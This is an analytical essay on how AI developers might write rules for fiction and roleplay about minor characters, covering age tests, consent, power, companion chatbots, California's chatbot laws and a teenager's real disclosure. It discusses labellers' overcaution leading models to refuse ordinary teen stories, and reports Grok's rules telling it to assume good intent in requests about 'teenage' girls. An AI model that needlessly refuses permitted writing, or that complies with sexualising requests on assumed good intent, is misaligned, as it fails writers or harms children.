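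The law in all four countries can therefore cover some text about invented minors, but the tests vary. A jury in London might have to consider whether a story would corrupt its readers, while one in Texas would weigh its literary value. Several of the tests also apply to a complete work, but a model is often asked for a single scene with no information about the rest of the book, or whether there is one. Criminal law also only sets the point at which a state may punish a writer, and a developer can reasonably adopt much stricter rules.

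### The case for using the frameworks anyway

The best reason to keep the frameworks is that they describe normal adolescence, which a prohibition does not. A model that learns about teenage characters mainly from examples of what to refuse may come to treat every teenage romance as suspect, because a prohibition does not establish that a jealous 14-year-old is an ordinary character. People who label training examples also have reason to be overcautious. Wrongly approving a scene could be a serious failure for which they are held responsible, whereas nobody is likely to complain to them if they wrongly refuse one. Without a positive account of adolescence to work from, their caution will gradually determine what the model writes.

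Safeguarding professionals can provide part of that account, and they have unusual authority on the subject. If a child protection charity tells adults to stay calm about first relationships, it is hard to call a policy team reckless for letting a model write about one. The NSPCC's allowance for mistakes by young people who are experimenting is also useful to novelists, because a book whose teenage characters always communicate clearly and respect every boundary would be dull.

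The frameworks can also correct prejudice. A social worker in Cornwall counted a teenager's sexuality as an amber concern. A labeller could easily make the same mistake and mark a crush between two boys as more sexual than the same crush between a boy and a girl. The green criteria, such as mutual interest and equal standing, don't depend on the sex of the couple, so a developer could use them to show labellers that both stories should get the same answer.

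The frameworks are a good source of subject matter, but they don't contain a standard for depiction. Suppose two writers describe the same couple, both 15, who like each other equally and have told their parents. One writes about the awkward silence when they sit down in the cinema. The other sexualises them. Professionals would rate the relationship green in both versions, because their criteria cover consent, age and power, which are the same in each.

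A developer can keep normal behaviour distinct from acceptable depiction by writing two lists. The first sets limits on depiction that apply to every character under 18, whatever the subject. The second names ordinary subjects that a model should be willing to write about within those limits. The developer shouldn't copy the second list straight from a safeguarding framework's green column, because for older teenagers that column includes sexual activity, and a labeller might take its inclusion as permission to describe it.

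The frameworks would also leave the second list rather short, because they were built to find problems and contain little about children who have none. Sex education teachers, writers of young adult fiction and teenagers themselves could each fill in much of the rest. Teenagers would probably add friendship before romance.

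## Age, consent and power when the people are invented

Safeguarding criteria depend on facts that adults can try to establish. A teacher worried about two pupils can check their ages, ask whether both wanted what happened, and notice whether one seems afraid of the other. Her answers may be incomplete, but she doesn't decide the facts. In fiction, the author invents them and can make a character willing, fearless or wise beyond her years by adding a sentence, so there is no independent way to check them.

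The criteria can still be useful for fiction. Most of those that professionals use to grade real behaviour don't help decide whether a model may write a passage at all, but they do help the model write it well. The main exception is age.

### Age

The NSPCC tells adults to consider a child's developmental ability as well as her age. A 15-year-old who understands relationships much as a ten-year-old does may need protection in a situation that her classmates could handle. The adult making this judgment has evidence for it, perhaps from school records or just from knowing the girl.

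An author who calls a 15-year-old character mature has no evidence of that maturity, because the character does not exist. If a rule on fiction took developmental age into account, an author could exempt any text about a 15-year-old by describing the character as mature, so the rule would prohibit nothing.

The author invents a character's age too, and can write "25" as easily as "mature". But a story about a 25-year-old is about a different person. She has a job or is looking for one, she has been an adult for seven years, and the other characters treat her accordingly. If only the number changes, the text still presents a child, and a rule has to take that into account.

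Developmental age would also cause trouble with adult characters. Suppose a novelist is writing about the marriage of two people in their thirties who both have learning disabilities. A model that estimated their "mental age" and treated them as children would refuse to help with an ordinary love story and insult many readers. Whether a disabled adult can consent to a relationship is a serious question, but it is separate from whether she is a minor.

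A fixed line at 18 is safer, partly because two people labelling the same story will usually give the same answer, which they would not do if they had to assess a character's maturity. The line is still arbitrary in the sense that nobody grows up overnight, and some 17-year-olds are more sensible than some adults.

A model will sometimes misjudge a character's age by a year or two, so the minimum age for sexual content also affects how young the characters in those mistakes are. If the minimum were 16, some of those mistakes would produce sexual content about 14- and 15-year-olds. With a minimum of 18, they would mostly involve characters of 16 or 17, though they would still be serious failures.

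The restriction limits writers less than it may seem to. A novel about two 17-year-olds in love can still include their quarrels, a kiss at the bus station and a letter that arrives too late. It loses only sexual content, which no AI developer should supply about characters of that age.

### Working out how old a character is

Many stories never state their characters' ages, so a rule also has to specify how a model should work them out. A reasonable rule would treat a character as a minor if the text states or implies an age under 18, or if it presents the character as a child, whatever age it states. A claim that the character is mature would not change this.

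The model rarely needs to apply this test. If a user asks for a story about two friends who fall out over a boy, the model can write it whether they are 16 or 19. Users would find it tiresome if the model asked for characters' ages before every party scene. Age matters when the content would be sexual, or when an adult character takes a romantic interest in someone who may be under 18.

The *Model Spec* includes an example of a refused story about a pupil and a teacher. The request implies the pupil's age by calling the character "a high-school freshman", and OpenAI (2025) treats the character as a minor. American pupils usually start high school at 14 or 15, so the school year shows that the character is a minor as firmly as a stated age would.

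xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave its model different advice about ambiguous words. According to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, published in January 2026, Grok's safety rules prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to sexually exploit children. But they also told the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage.

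The words "teenage" and "girls" can describe adults, since people of 18 and 19 are teenagers and plenty of women in their forties go out with "the girls". But most of the ages that "teenage" covers are under 18, which matters when a request is sexual and the word is the only clue to a character's age. Assuming good intent doesn't help, since a well-meaning user can still ask for something that the model should not write. The safer rule is for the model to refuse sexual content when there is real doubt about whether a character is an adult, without restricting the rest of the story.

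An unstated age does not by itself put a character's adulthood in doubt. Adult fiction seldom gives the ages of its divorced surgeons or couples arguing about the mortgage, but the context will usually make it clear to a model that they are adults. Uncertainty tends to arise when the text shows nothing of a character's adult life or gives mixed signs.

A school setting is the most common ambiguous sign of a character's age. A teacher, a caretaker or a guest at a twenty-year reunion is plainly an adult. A pupil is usually a minor, but some pupils turn 18 before they leave. A developer could reasonably refuse sexual content about any school pupil, including one whose age the text gives as 18, because the lessons, the uniform and the teachers' authority all present the character as a child. This rule will occasionally treat an 18-year-old character as a minor, but the writer can still include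 the character's exams, friendships and first job.

Characters also grow older. In a family saga, two children may meet at seven, go out at 16 and marry at 30. A model should judge each scene by the characters' ages in that scene, so the marriage doesn't affect what it may write about them at 16. The chapters about them as adults come under the developer's ordinary rules for adult characters. If a woman of 50 recalls having her first boyfriend at 15, the limits on depicting a minor apply to her younger self, even though the narrator is an adult.

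In fantasy, the opposite problem is a character who is supposedly very old but written as a child. A spirit may be 900 years old but have a child's body and manner and attend primary school. For the purposes of the prohibition, that character is a minor. The stated age can still matter to the plot, as in a sad story about a being who remembers the Crusades but has to ask permission to stay up late. An immortal who looks and lives like an adult does not raise this problem.

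Lauren Mastrosa, the novelist convicted in New South Wales, made a similar argument about a book that was not a fantasy. She argued that her main character was clearly identified as an adult, but the magistrate was not persuaded, according to K24 Digital's *Author convicted after court rules erotic novel sexualised children*. A local court's decision under state law doesn't bind an AI developer elsewhere, but it shows that a test based on the whole presentation is workable, since the magistrate applied it to a complete novel.

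### Physical development

Adults in safeguarding use physical development mostly to notice inequality between children. Puberty can also be a subject of fiction, and a model can write about it as something that happens to the character.

A story can describe puberty without sexualising the character by focusing on what the changes mean to the person living with them. A boy who has grown four inches since Easter may keep knocking over glasses and find that his football has got worse. A girl who is the last in her class to start may lie awake wondering whether she is ill, and be too embarrassed to ask the doctor. Another may be so tall at 12 that teachers expect her to be sensible, which she finds unfair.

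Physical development can't show how old a character is. Doctors often describe puberty with the Tanner scale, which has five stages from childhood to physical maturity. James Tanner, the British paediatrician it is named after, objected to its use as evidence of age. In 1998 he and the American paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom published a letter in the journal *Pediatrics*, titled *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age*. One of them had served as an expert in several US federal prosecutions over alleged child abuse images, in which witnesses had used the stages to estimate the ages of the people shown.

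Rosenbloom and Tanner (1998) called estimating a person's age from a Tanner stage "a wholly illegitimate use of Tanner staging". They argued that no equation exists for converting a stage into an age. Even if one did, doctors' errors in assigning the stage would carry over into the estimated age. Assigning the stage from a photograph instead of a clinical examination makes those errors larger, by an unknown amount. The scale was meant to identify children who mature early or late, which a doctor can do only if the child's age is already known.

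The research behind the scale is another reason for caution. Marshall and Tanner (1969) followed 192 white British girls, mostly from poorer families, who lived in a children's home, and a single observer made all the assessments. The study's main point was how much the girls varied, even within that narrow group.

Later studies have supported the warning. *Use of Tanner stages to estimate chronological age* (Oliván-Gonzalvo, Sánchez-Quiroz and de la Parte-Serna, 2021) reviewed seven studies and concluded that the method does not work for people at stages 3 to 5. At stages 1 and 2, it may help to show that someone is under 18, but not to determine their age. In one of the studies, specialists and lay people in Italy and Germany estimated the ages of 11 adult women from photographs. Paediatricians judged the women to be under 18 in 73% of their estimates in Italy and 95% in Germany, compared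 with 50% and 76% for lay people.

The letter was mainly about the risk that courts would mistake adults for children. A rule on fiction also has to prevent the reverse mistake, treating a minor as an adult because the text describes a mature body. Many people reach the last stage of the scale at about 15, so a physically mature character may be three years under 18. If the text says she is 15, she is 15 regardless of how it describes her body.

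Kutz's reply to the letter matters more for fiction than it did in the original debate. As Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues recount, Kutz pointed out that some laws cover anyone who appears to be a minor, so general appearance is relevant even when it doesn't prove age. European Union law, for example, includes material that shows a person "appearing to be a child". Kutz still advised great care from stage 3 upwards.

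An invented character has no birth certificate, so how the text presents her matters a great deal. The photograph studies, in which paediatricians mistook adult women for girls, are a good reason not to judge her age by her body alone. A labeller could easily make the same mistake with a character described as small and slight. A 34-year-old architect who is five feet tall and gets asked for identification in bars is an adult. Before treating a character as a child despite her stated adult age, a model should look for evidence beyond youthful looks, such as childish behaviour, a child's place in the household, or other characters who treat her as a child.

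Richard Wortley, a professor at University College London, told Reuters Health in 2012 that physical definitions of a child are "inherently problematic" and that most laws around the world rely on chronological age. Chronological age is also a better basis than physical features for a rule on fictional characters.

### Consent and mutuality

When a professional asks whether two teenagers agreed to something, she learns about their actual wishes, which can change what she does next. A fictional character has no wishes apart from the text, and says yes only because the author wrote it.

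Any author could meet a consent requirement by writing that the character consents, and the result would still be sexual content about a minor. The rule therefore has to be that a minor character's consent never makes such content acceptable, however clearly or often the text states it.

The prohibition on sexual content applies to a character under 18 whether or not the character consents. Labellers may need to hear this explicitly, because those who also label stories about adults will have learned that consent makes a scene less of a problem. OpenAI, for example, lists non-consensual sexual activity among the things its models should not depict without a suitable context, such as an artistic or historical one.

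Because invented characters can't give real consent, whether they agree or refuse has little bearing on what a story may include. A novel may deal with a coercive relationship between teenagers, and the limits on sexual content are the same as for a happy one. Consent still matters to how the story is written, because readers learn something about relationships from both kinds of story, and a model that can't distinguish agreement from pressure will write both badly.

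Mutuality is especially useful here because it draws attention to what each character thinks is happening. Suppose Priya and Tom, both 14, have been "together" for a week. Tom believes they are in love. Priya said yes because her three closest friends have boyfriends and she was tired of being the one who didn't. Paton and Bromfield include this kind of self-induced pressure in their second band. Nobody has forced Priya, and Tom has done nothing wrong. A model with some grasp of the distinction could write an awkward, funny and slightly painful break-up without making Tom a predator or pretending Priya is smitten.

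The same criterion can help in writing a healthy relationship. Characters who respect each other notice when the other has gone quiet. One may ask before taking the other's hand, or change the plan for Saturday without sulking. Small actions like these show mutual respect better than a speech about it would.

### Power, coercion and secrecy

These criteria transfer best to fiction. They help an adult recognise exploitation that a real child may not recognise herself, and they can help a model recognise the same pattern in a story it is given, even if nobody in the story names it.

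A 26-year-old music teacher gives a 16-year-old pupil extra lessons, tells her that nobody else understands her talent, and asks her not to mention their messages to her parents. He has authority over her marks and ten more years of experience, and the secrecy protects him more than her. A safeguarding lead would act at once, even though nothing sexual has happened. A model writing this story should portray the teacher's behaviour as harmful rather than romantic.

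That doesn't require a narrator who condemns him. The girl may tell the story herself and believe that it is the great love of her life, because it often feels that way from inside. The model can write her happiness convincingly and still include events that let the reader see the harm before she does. She has stopped seeing her friends, she now lies to her mother, and he becomes cold whenever she mentions university.

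Suppose a user asks for the same material as a sweet love story with a happy ending and no sexual content. The ban on sexual content may not cover this request. Anthropic has a separate clause against promoting "pedophilic relationships", which could cover a story that makes the teacher's pursuit seem desirable. But there is some doubt about whether the clause covers older teenagers, because clinicians use "pedophilic" for an interest in much younger children. A developer could remove the doubt by saying that its model should not present an adult's romantic pursuit of anyone under 18 as desirable. The model could then offer to write a version that shows what the teacher is doing.

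This is the only place where power affects what a model should agree to write, and its effect needs sensible limits. A couple in the same school year may be 17 and 18 for a few months. If a developer applied the sentence about adults mechanically, the older student would count as a predator from their 18th birthday. The power criterion prevents this because that student has no more authority, money or experience than a week earlier, so a model can go on treating the two as equals. The prohibition on sexual content still applies, since one of them is 17.

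When both characters are teenagers, a power imbalance should affect only how the story treats their relationship. The Department for Education's marker of an age gap of about two years is a reason to look closely at a real case, but it would make a poor cut-off for fiction. A model should accept a request for a story about a 14-year-old who has a crush on a 17-year-old boy in the school orchestra. If the older boy takes advantage of the crush, the age difference becomes part of what the story is about.

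It also matters who benefits from secrecy. The NSPCC says that particularly secretive behaviour may be a cause for concern. An adult often can't find out why two real teenagers are hiding something, but an author has to know. Two girls who keep their relationship from a hostile family are protecting each other, and the reader will probably hope they succeed. The music teacher wants secrecy because he would otherwise lose his job. A model would spoil the first story if it treated both secrets as sinister, and would misrepresent the second if it treated both as romantic.

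### Frequency, distress and response to adults

Some criteria take time to apply. Queensland Health describes developmentally expected behaviour as infrequent and easy for an adult to redirect. To judge this, a teacher has to watch for a while, speak to the child and then see how the child responds.

A request for a single scene contains no history of a character's behavior. If the user adds that the behavior happened only once, or that it stopped as soon as a teacher objected, these are plot details rather than observations, and they can't make a sexual passage acceptable. Repeated behavior can't make an ordinary story unacceptable either, because that would rule out a novel about a boy who keeps pestering a classmate.

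Distress is an equally weak test of what to allow. A real child's distress is an urgent sign that something may be wrong, though its absence proves little. In fiction, the author decides whether a character is distressed, so her seeming untroubled doesn't make sexual content about her acceptable, and her great distress is no reason to refuse a story about what happened to her. If a model treated distress in fiction as a warning sign, it would refuse most often when a writer was taking the harm seriously.

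These criteria are excellent material for a plot, though, because a novel also takes place over time. Callum might, for example, keep messaging a girl who has told him she isn't interested. His form tutor explains why it has to stop, and he is mortified. In one version of the book he apologises, badly, and spends the spring learning to be her friend. In another he waits three weeks and starts again from a new account. Both versions could have the same opening chapter, but the first stays close to what professionals would call inappropriate, while the second moves towards something more serious.

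Paton and Bromfield's point that shame can look like anger helps make such a character believable. If a model makes every sorry teenager look sorry, it will write a tidy scene of remorse. Callum might slam a door instead, and the tutor might have to work out what that means.

### Social acceptability

Safeguarding professionals ask whether the people around a child find her behaviour acceptable, because a child who has broken no rule she knows of needs a different response from one who has ignored several. In Paton and Bromfield's framework, a peer group's acceptance may help to keep behaviour in the second band, but behaviour in the third band or above is generally unacceptable "regardless of context".

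Norms about teenage relationships vary too much to be a useful test of what a model may write. The general age of consent is 14 in Portugal and 16 in England. Some religious families expect no dating before an engagement, while their neighbours may invite a 15-year-old's boyfriend on holiday. If local norms decided what was acceptable to depict, a writer could change what was allowed by moving the story to another country, another century or an invented planet.

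They are very useful for getting a story right. A girl from a strict family may feel that walking home with a boy is a major act of rebellion, and a model that treats the walk as trivial will miss the point of the scene. It also shouldn't assume that her parents are villains or that she secretly wants the life of the girl next door, since she may agree with her parents and still like the boy.

Historical fiction is the hardest case, because the characters may approve of something most readers now find appalling. In a hypothetical novel set in England in the 1450s, Alys is 14 and heiress to some good farmland, and her uncle marries her to a landowner of 31. Her relatives are pleased, the priest has no objection, and her older cousin married at the same age.

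A model can help with nearly all of this book. It can write the bargaining over the land, the wedding feast, and the journey to a house where Alys knows nobody. It can show that she misses her sisters, that the servants don't know whether to obey her, and that she is frightened of childbirth because it killed her mother. The uncle can be affectionate and believe he has done well by her, since making him secretly ashamed to reassure a modern reader would be bad history.

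The model can't write a sexual scene between Alys and her husband, or present her as an object of his desire for the reader to share. She is 14, and neither the marriage nor the custom of the time changes that. Her vows don't count as permission, because no character's consent does. If the plot requires the reader to know that the marriage was consummated, a sentence of plain fact is enough.

Power matters more to the novel than any other criterion. Alys's husband controls her money, her household and whether she may visit her family. The author can show that a girl had no say without the vocabulary of safeguarding, which no one in the 1450s would have used. The author should not turn the husband's pursuit of her into a romance merely because her family approves. If he dies and she chooses a second husband at 27, she is an adult in those chapters.

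This does impose a modern rule on the past, as a historical novelist may complain, but the rule applies to a text being written now, not to what people believed in the 1450s. Later drama suggests that they did not all agree about early marriage. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Juliet is 13 and her mother points out that younger girls in Verona already have children. Her father at first wants to wait another two years before she marries, and says that girls who become mothers so early are damaged by it. A writer who looks for such disagreement will often find it, and it makes for a better scene than a family in which everyone agrees.

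### Which criteria carry over

| Criterion | Use with a real child | Use in a story | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological age | Helps adults judge what to expect | Determines whether the limits for minors apply | Transfers, as a fixed line at 18 |
| Developmental age | Adjusts expectations to the child's understanding | Helps describe a character | Can't decide permission |
| Physical development | Can reveal inequality between children | Supplies experiences of growing up | Subject matter only, and no evidence that a character is an adult |
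| Consent and mutuality | Show whether each child freely agreed and understood | Show whether a non-sexual relationship is healthy | Guidance only, and never makes sexual content about a minor acceptable |
| Power, coercion and secrecy | Help adults recognise exploitation | Help a model present an adult's pursuit of a teenager as harm | Transfer best, mainly as guidance on treatment |
| Frequency, distress and response to adults | Show over time how serious a problem is | Give a plot its development | Plot material only |
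| Social acceptability | Helps adults understand behaviour in its setting | Shapes what characters believe and expect | Useful for realism, but can't decide permission |

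## Stories, roleplay and real disclosures

Leah, who is 15, is waiting at a bus stop for a boy she likes. In a short story, a narrator describes her, and neither the user nor the model takes part. In roleplay, the user might type Leah's lines while the model answers as the boy. The scene may also be real, with a girl telling the model about a boy who asked her to meet him there and not to tell her mother.

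The events at the bus stop are the same in each exchange, but the safeguarding frameworks have a different use each time. The story involves no child to protect, so the frameworks can only help the model write Leah well. The girl with the real boyfriend is describing her own life, which is what professionals designed the frameworks for. Roleplay falls between these, because the text is fiction but the user takes part in it. If the model says "I've missed you" as the boy, it is also acting romantically towards a real person, who may be 15 herself.

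Flirting is normal at 15, but that doesn't make such a roleplay harmless. Professionals grade flirting between teenagers green because both want it and take part as equals. A chatbot isn't a teenager's equal. It never has to leave, she can't hurt its feelings by losing interest, and the company that runs it may earn more if she stays. She also gets no practice in noticing what another person wants, which is much of what a first relationship teaches.

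Some interactive stories are hard to classify as either stories or roleplay. A gamebook may address the user as "you" and let her decide whether to go to the dance. A useful test is whether the affection in the text is directed at the user herself or only at the character she is making choices for.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added a set of Under-18 Principles to its *Model Spec* on 18 December 2025. They cover ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, and the rest of the specification still applies to those users too. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

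- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- "treat teens like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

OpenAI applies its Under-18 Principles through what it calls the "system" level of authority, which ranks just below its hard rules and lets it vary instructions with a user's age. A system message can instruct the model to follow the principles in a particular conversation, and the user can't override that message. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the under-18 version and lets adults verify their age. Some adults will lose features until they do, but the opposite default would expose some children to adult roleplay.

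The limit on romance applies to the model's own role. ChatGPT may not engage in first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with a teenager, even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. CW Pakistan adds that ChatGPT can't act as a teenager's girlfriend or boyfriend or describe physical intimacy with the user, even in a story. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote at the end of August that the principles "prohibit romantic engagement" in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

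A fictional setting makes no difference because it doesn't change who receives the affection. The model is courting a 14-year-old user whether it plays a Regency duke or a modern boyfriend.

A strict reading of "educational" would stop the model from helping with some reasonable requests. A pupil playing Juliet in the school production may want someone to read Romeo's lines while she learns hers, and a shy boy may want to rehearse asking a classmate out. The model could not play either part, but it could still explain the scene to her or suggest a few things for him to say. OpenAI could reasonably allow both rehearsals, but any exception would have to distinguish them from a long romance that a user has labelled as practice.

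Third-person stories differ from roleplay because a narrator who describes Leah's crush is not courting the user. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the classifier policies it released for outside developers in March 2026. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six categories, including "Romantic or violent roleplay" and "Graphic sexual content", but none for romance as a subject. OpenAI also warns that developers who can't turn safety goals into precise rules may end up with "overly broad filtering", which here would mean blocking Leah's story along with the duke.

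The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, reviewed an early draft of the principles, but OpenAI doesn't report what it changed as a result. In the announcement, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encourages developers to take "developmentally appropriate precautions" and to be more protective of younger users. He also wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. This supports the general approach, but Evans doesn't endorse the particular limits on roleplay. His advice to protect younger users more is closer to how safeguarding professionals think than a single set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17. For romantic roleplay, though, a single limit makes sense, because a chatbot isn't a peer to a teenager of any age.

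### Companion chatbots and the law

Companion chatbots are built for continuing social interaction, often with a character the user chooses or designs. Character.AI, one of the best-known companies, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says the restriction has applied since 25 November 2025 and that teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters.

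The company therefore replaced the conversation with Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as a visual fiction format in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. The format is much like the gamebook, and whether it counts as roleplay depends on whether a character can still romantically pursue the user.

In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who lose an AI companion too quickly may be at risk of self-harm or suicide. That is a reason to withdraw such a product carefully and to tell parents beforehand. It also suggests that some users had become strongly attached.

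Meta, which withdrew its permissive internal standard in August 2025, also promised to keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users designed for sexual roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from October 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it the first such law with protections tailored to minors. Those protections are modest. Under the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The law doesn't mention romance, so a chatbot that gave the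 required reminders could still play a 14-year-old's boyfriend all evening.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but halted it after other campaigners objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators included parts of that proposal in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. His parents campaigned for the bill, and the legislators who wrote it blame ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

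The final text (CalMatters, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". Legislators seem to have added this requirement late, since the committee's detailed summary of the June version doesn't include it.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Users protected as minors | Those the company knows are minors | Those it identifies as under 18, or everyone if it doesn't determine ages |
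| Romance | Not mentioned | Reasonable measures against romantic interest in the child |
| Telling an adult | Not mentioned | Reasonable measures against discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult |
| Information about abuse | Not mentioned | Explicitly allowed if appropriate to the child's age |

The words "in the child" might let a company claim that, when a girl plays Leah and the chatbot plays the boy, the romantic interest is in Leah. The word "simulating" makes that claim weak, and the bill was plainly meant to cover such cases. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists "romantic roleplaying" among the outputs that companies must take measures to prevent. A third-person story about two teenagers doesn't express interest in the user, so this clause shouldn't affect it.

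Adam's Law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Eichen and Leong also explain that companies will have to rely on age signals from app stores and operating systems, or on stronger checks where no signal is available. Under the draft rules for those checks, a user's own statement of age would not be enough.

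Adam's Law appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for them when it takes effect in January 2027, but the replacement duties, including the ban on simulated romance, don't start until July. Unless another provision covers those months, neither the ban nor the older, weaker protections will apply. SB 243's general requirement for a suicide and self-harm protocol will remain.

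Other governments have acted more slowly or taken different approaches. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages. US senators proposed a bill that would ban chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). At the end of August 2026, O'Leary still described an "absence of federal action".

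### When an adult asks the model to play a minor

The Under-18 Principles and the Californian laws protect child users, so they offer little guidance on a 40-year-old man who asks a model to play a 15-year-old girl on a first date. Suppose he says his character is also 15 and that the two will only share some chips and walk home. If two real teenagers went on that date, a professional would grade it green.

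The model should still refuse. The grade describes two 15-year-olds, but the only person taking part is an adult man. Whatever age he gives his character, each reply would present a minor as his romantic partner and address her affection to him. Keeping the date chaste doesn't change this, because a text can sexualise a child without a sexual act.

Published rules support this refusal, some more clearly than others. Meta's replacement guidelines cover this request directly. Anthropic's clauses on paedophilic relationships and on sexualising minors both extend to roleplay, and an adult's romance with a child character falls under both. OpenAI's rules for users ban sexual roleplay involving minors but don't specifically mention chaste romance, and it would be better if the ban included it.

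An adult novelist loses little from this. She can ask for the same first date as a third-person scene, where the two characters speak to each other rather than to her. The model can also play a child when no romance is involved. For example, a trainee teacher might want to practise responding to a 12-year-old pupil who says he is being bullied, and refusing because of the pupil's age would deny the teacher useful safeguarding training.

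### A question about a real boyfriend

Nadia, who is 15, tells a model that her boyfriend keeps pressuring her to do sexual things after she has said no. He says she would agree if she loved him, and he has told her to keep their relationship secret. She wants to know whether this is normal.

A crude classifier might block the conversation because it involves a minor and a sexual subject. Nadia would then learn that the subject is forbidden, which is roughly what her boyfriend has already told her. The rules don't require a block. OpenAI's prohibition allows sex education and non-graphic accounts of harm, and Adam's Law expressly permits information about abuse. The model can answer her without asking for sexual details.

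The grading criteria help determine what the model should say. It is normal for two people to want different things and for one of them to be disappointed. Pushing on after a "no" is pressure, and making Nadia's agreement a test of love adds to it. If she eventually gives in, that won't show that she agreed freely. The model should tell her clearly that this isn't how a healthy relationship works, that she doesn't owe him a yes, and that the pressure isn't her fault.

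The secrecy is harder to interpret, so the model could ask what she thinks would happen if someone knew. If her boyfriend fears his strict parents, the secrecy may mean little by itself, though the pressure is still wrong. If he gets angry at the idea of her talking to anyone, the secrecy is keeping her from people who could help.

His age matters too, and Nadia hasn't mentioned it. If he is 15, both of them may need an adult's help. If he is 24, he is an adult pursuing a child, and she needs protection from him even if he stops pressuring her. The model can ask how old he is and explain the reason for the question.

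The model should not tell her that her boyfriend is an abuser, or that her case is "red". She may love him, and she may stop talking if she has to defend him. Hackett's principle of describing the behaviour without labelling the child applies here too. The model can be definite about the pressure while leaving open what kind of person he is.

Then the model should help her reach someone who can act, such as a parent, an aunt, a teacher she likes or the safeguarding lead at her school. A confidential helpline, such as Childline in the UK, may be easier for a first conversation. The model should ask which adult she would find easiest to tell rather than insist on her parents, who may be the people she is most afraid of telling. It could also help her work out an opening sentence, which is often the hardest part. If she is in immediate danger, it should tell her to call the emergency services.

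The model shouldn't offer to keep Nadia's secret, because it can't guarantee secrecy. OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with teenagers. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, Adam's Law will require companies to warn the child that the parent may be notified about signs of risk. But the law's specific duty to alert a parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line covers only suicide and self-harm. It wouldn't require the company to alert anyone about Nadia's boyfriend, so an adult may find out only if she decides to tell one.

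A school safeguarding lead could do much more than the model. She could confirm both pupils' ages, speak to the boy separately and ask colleagues whether they had noticed anything. She might find that another girl had complained about him last year. She could change a timetable, call social services, and see whether Nadia looked any better later in the week. The model has only Nadia's account, which may leave out the worst part because she is embarrassed. It also can't check whether her boyfriend is reading over her shoulder, so it should ask whether she can talk safely before suggesting that she save any messages.

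The model also may not have access to what a child told it last week. Under Adam's Law, chatbots will by default not carry memories between conversations with children, except for information needed to keep a child safe. O'Leary argues that memory can help a model recognise concerning patterns. That matters in safeguarding, but a stored record of Nadia's relationship could also hurt her if the wrong person opened her account.

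So the model can tell her what pressure is, but it can't assess her case as a professional would. It doesn't need that assessment to tell her that the pressure is wrong and that she deserves help.

Disclosures can also begin inside fiction. A girl playing Leah might suddenly type that her own boyfriend does this too. The model should then stop playing the boy and answer as itself, because an offer of help shouldn't come from a character who has just been demanding secrecy. A request for a sad story about a controlling boyfriend is much weaker evidence that something has happened to the user. Plenty of teenagers write about things that have never happened to them, and interrogating them would lead them to write elsewhere. The model can write the story and briefly mention that the user can talk about anything in it that feels familiar.

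The message might also come from Nadia's boyfriend, asking how to persuade her. The model should tell him to stop, because she has already answered. But if he is 15, he is also a child who may need help, and a reply that only condemns him will probably end the conversation before he gets it. The model could also explain why repeated asking is pressure, suggest how he might apologise without expecting anything in return, and encourage him to talk to an adult he trusts.

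## Turning the distinctions into rules a model can apply

A developer who accepts these distinctions still has to write them down in a form that labellers, models and classifiers can follow. The three obvious options are to copy the professionals' grades, to write a single prohibition and not mention the rest of adolescence, or to write the prohibition and then explain how to write about romance, puberty and abuse within it.

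### Three designs

A rule that copied the grades would fail because they apply to what characters do, not to how a text presents them. Under such a rule, the model would write freely about green behaviour, take care with amber and refuse red. Its supporters could point out that the grades come from people who work with real teenagers, and that a policy team starting from scratch would probably do worse. The rule would also reassure a nervous labeller that a first relationship is ordinary.

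A single prohibition, such as "never write sexual content about anyone under 18", is easy to remember and has no degrees to argue over. It leaves everything else to the model's general judgement, which is often good. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, published in 2026, reports that six models refused only 30 times in 40,800 tests, which put 17 prompts to each model about each of 400 books, half of them restricted. Answering questions about a published novel is easier than writing a new scene, but the result suggests that difficult subjects don't automatically make models refuse.

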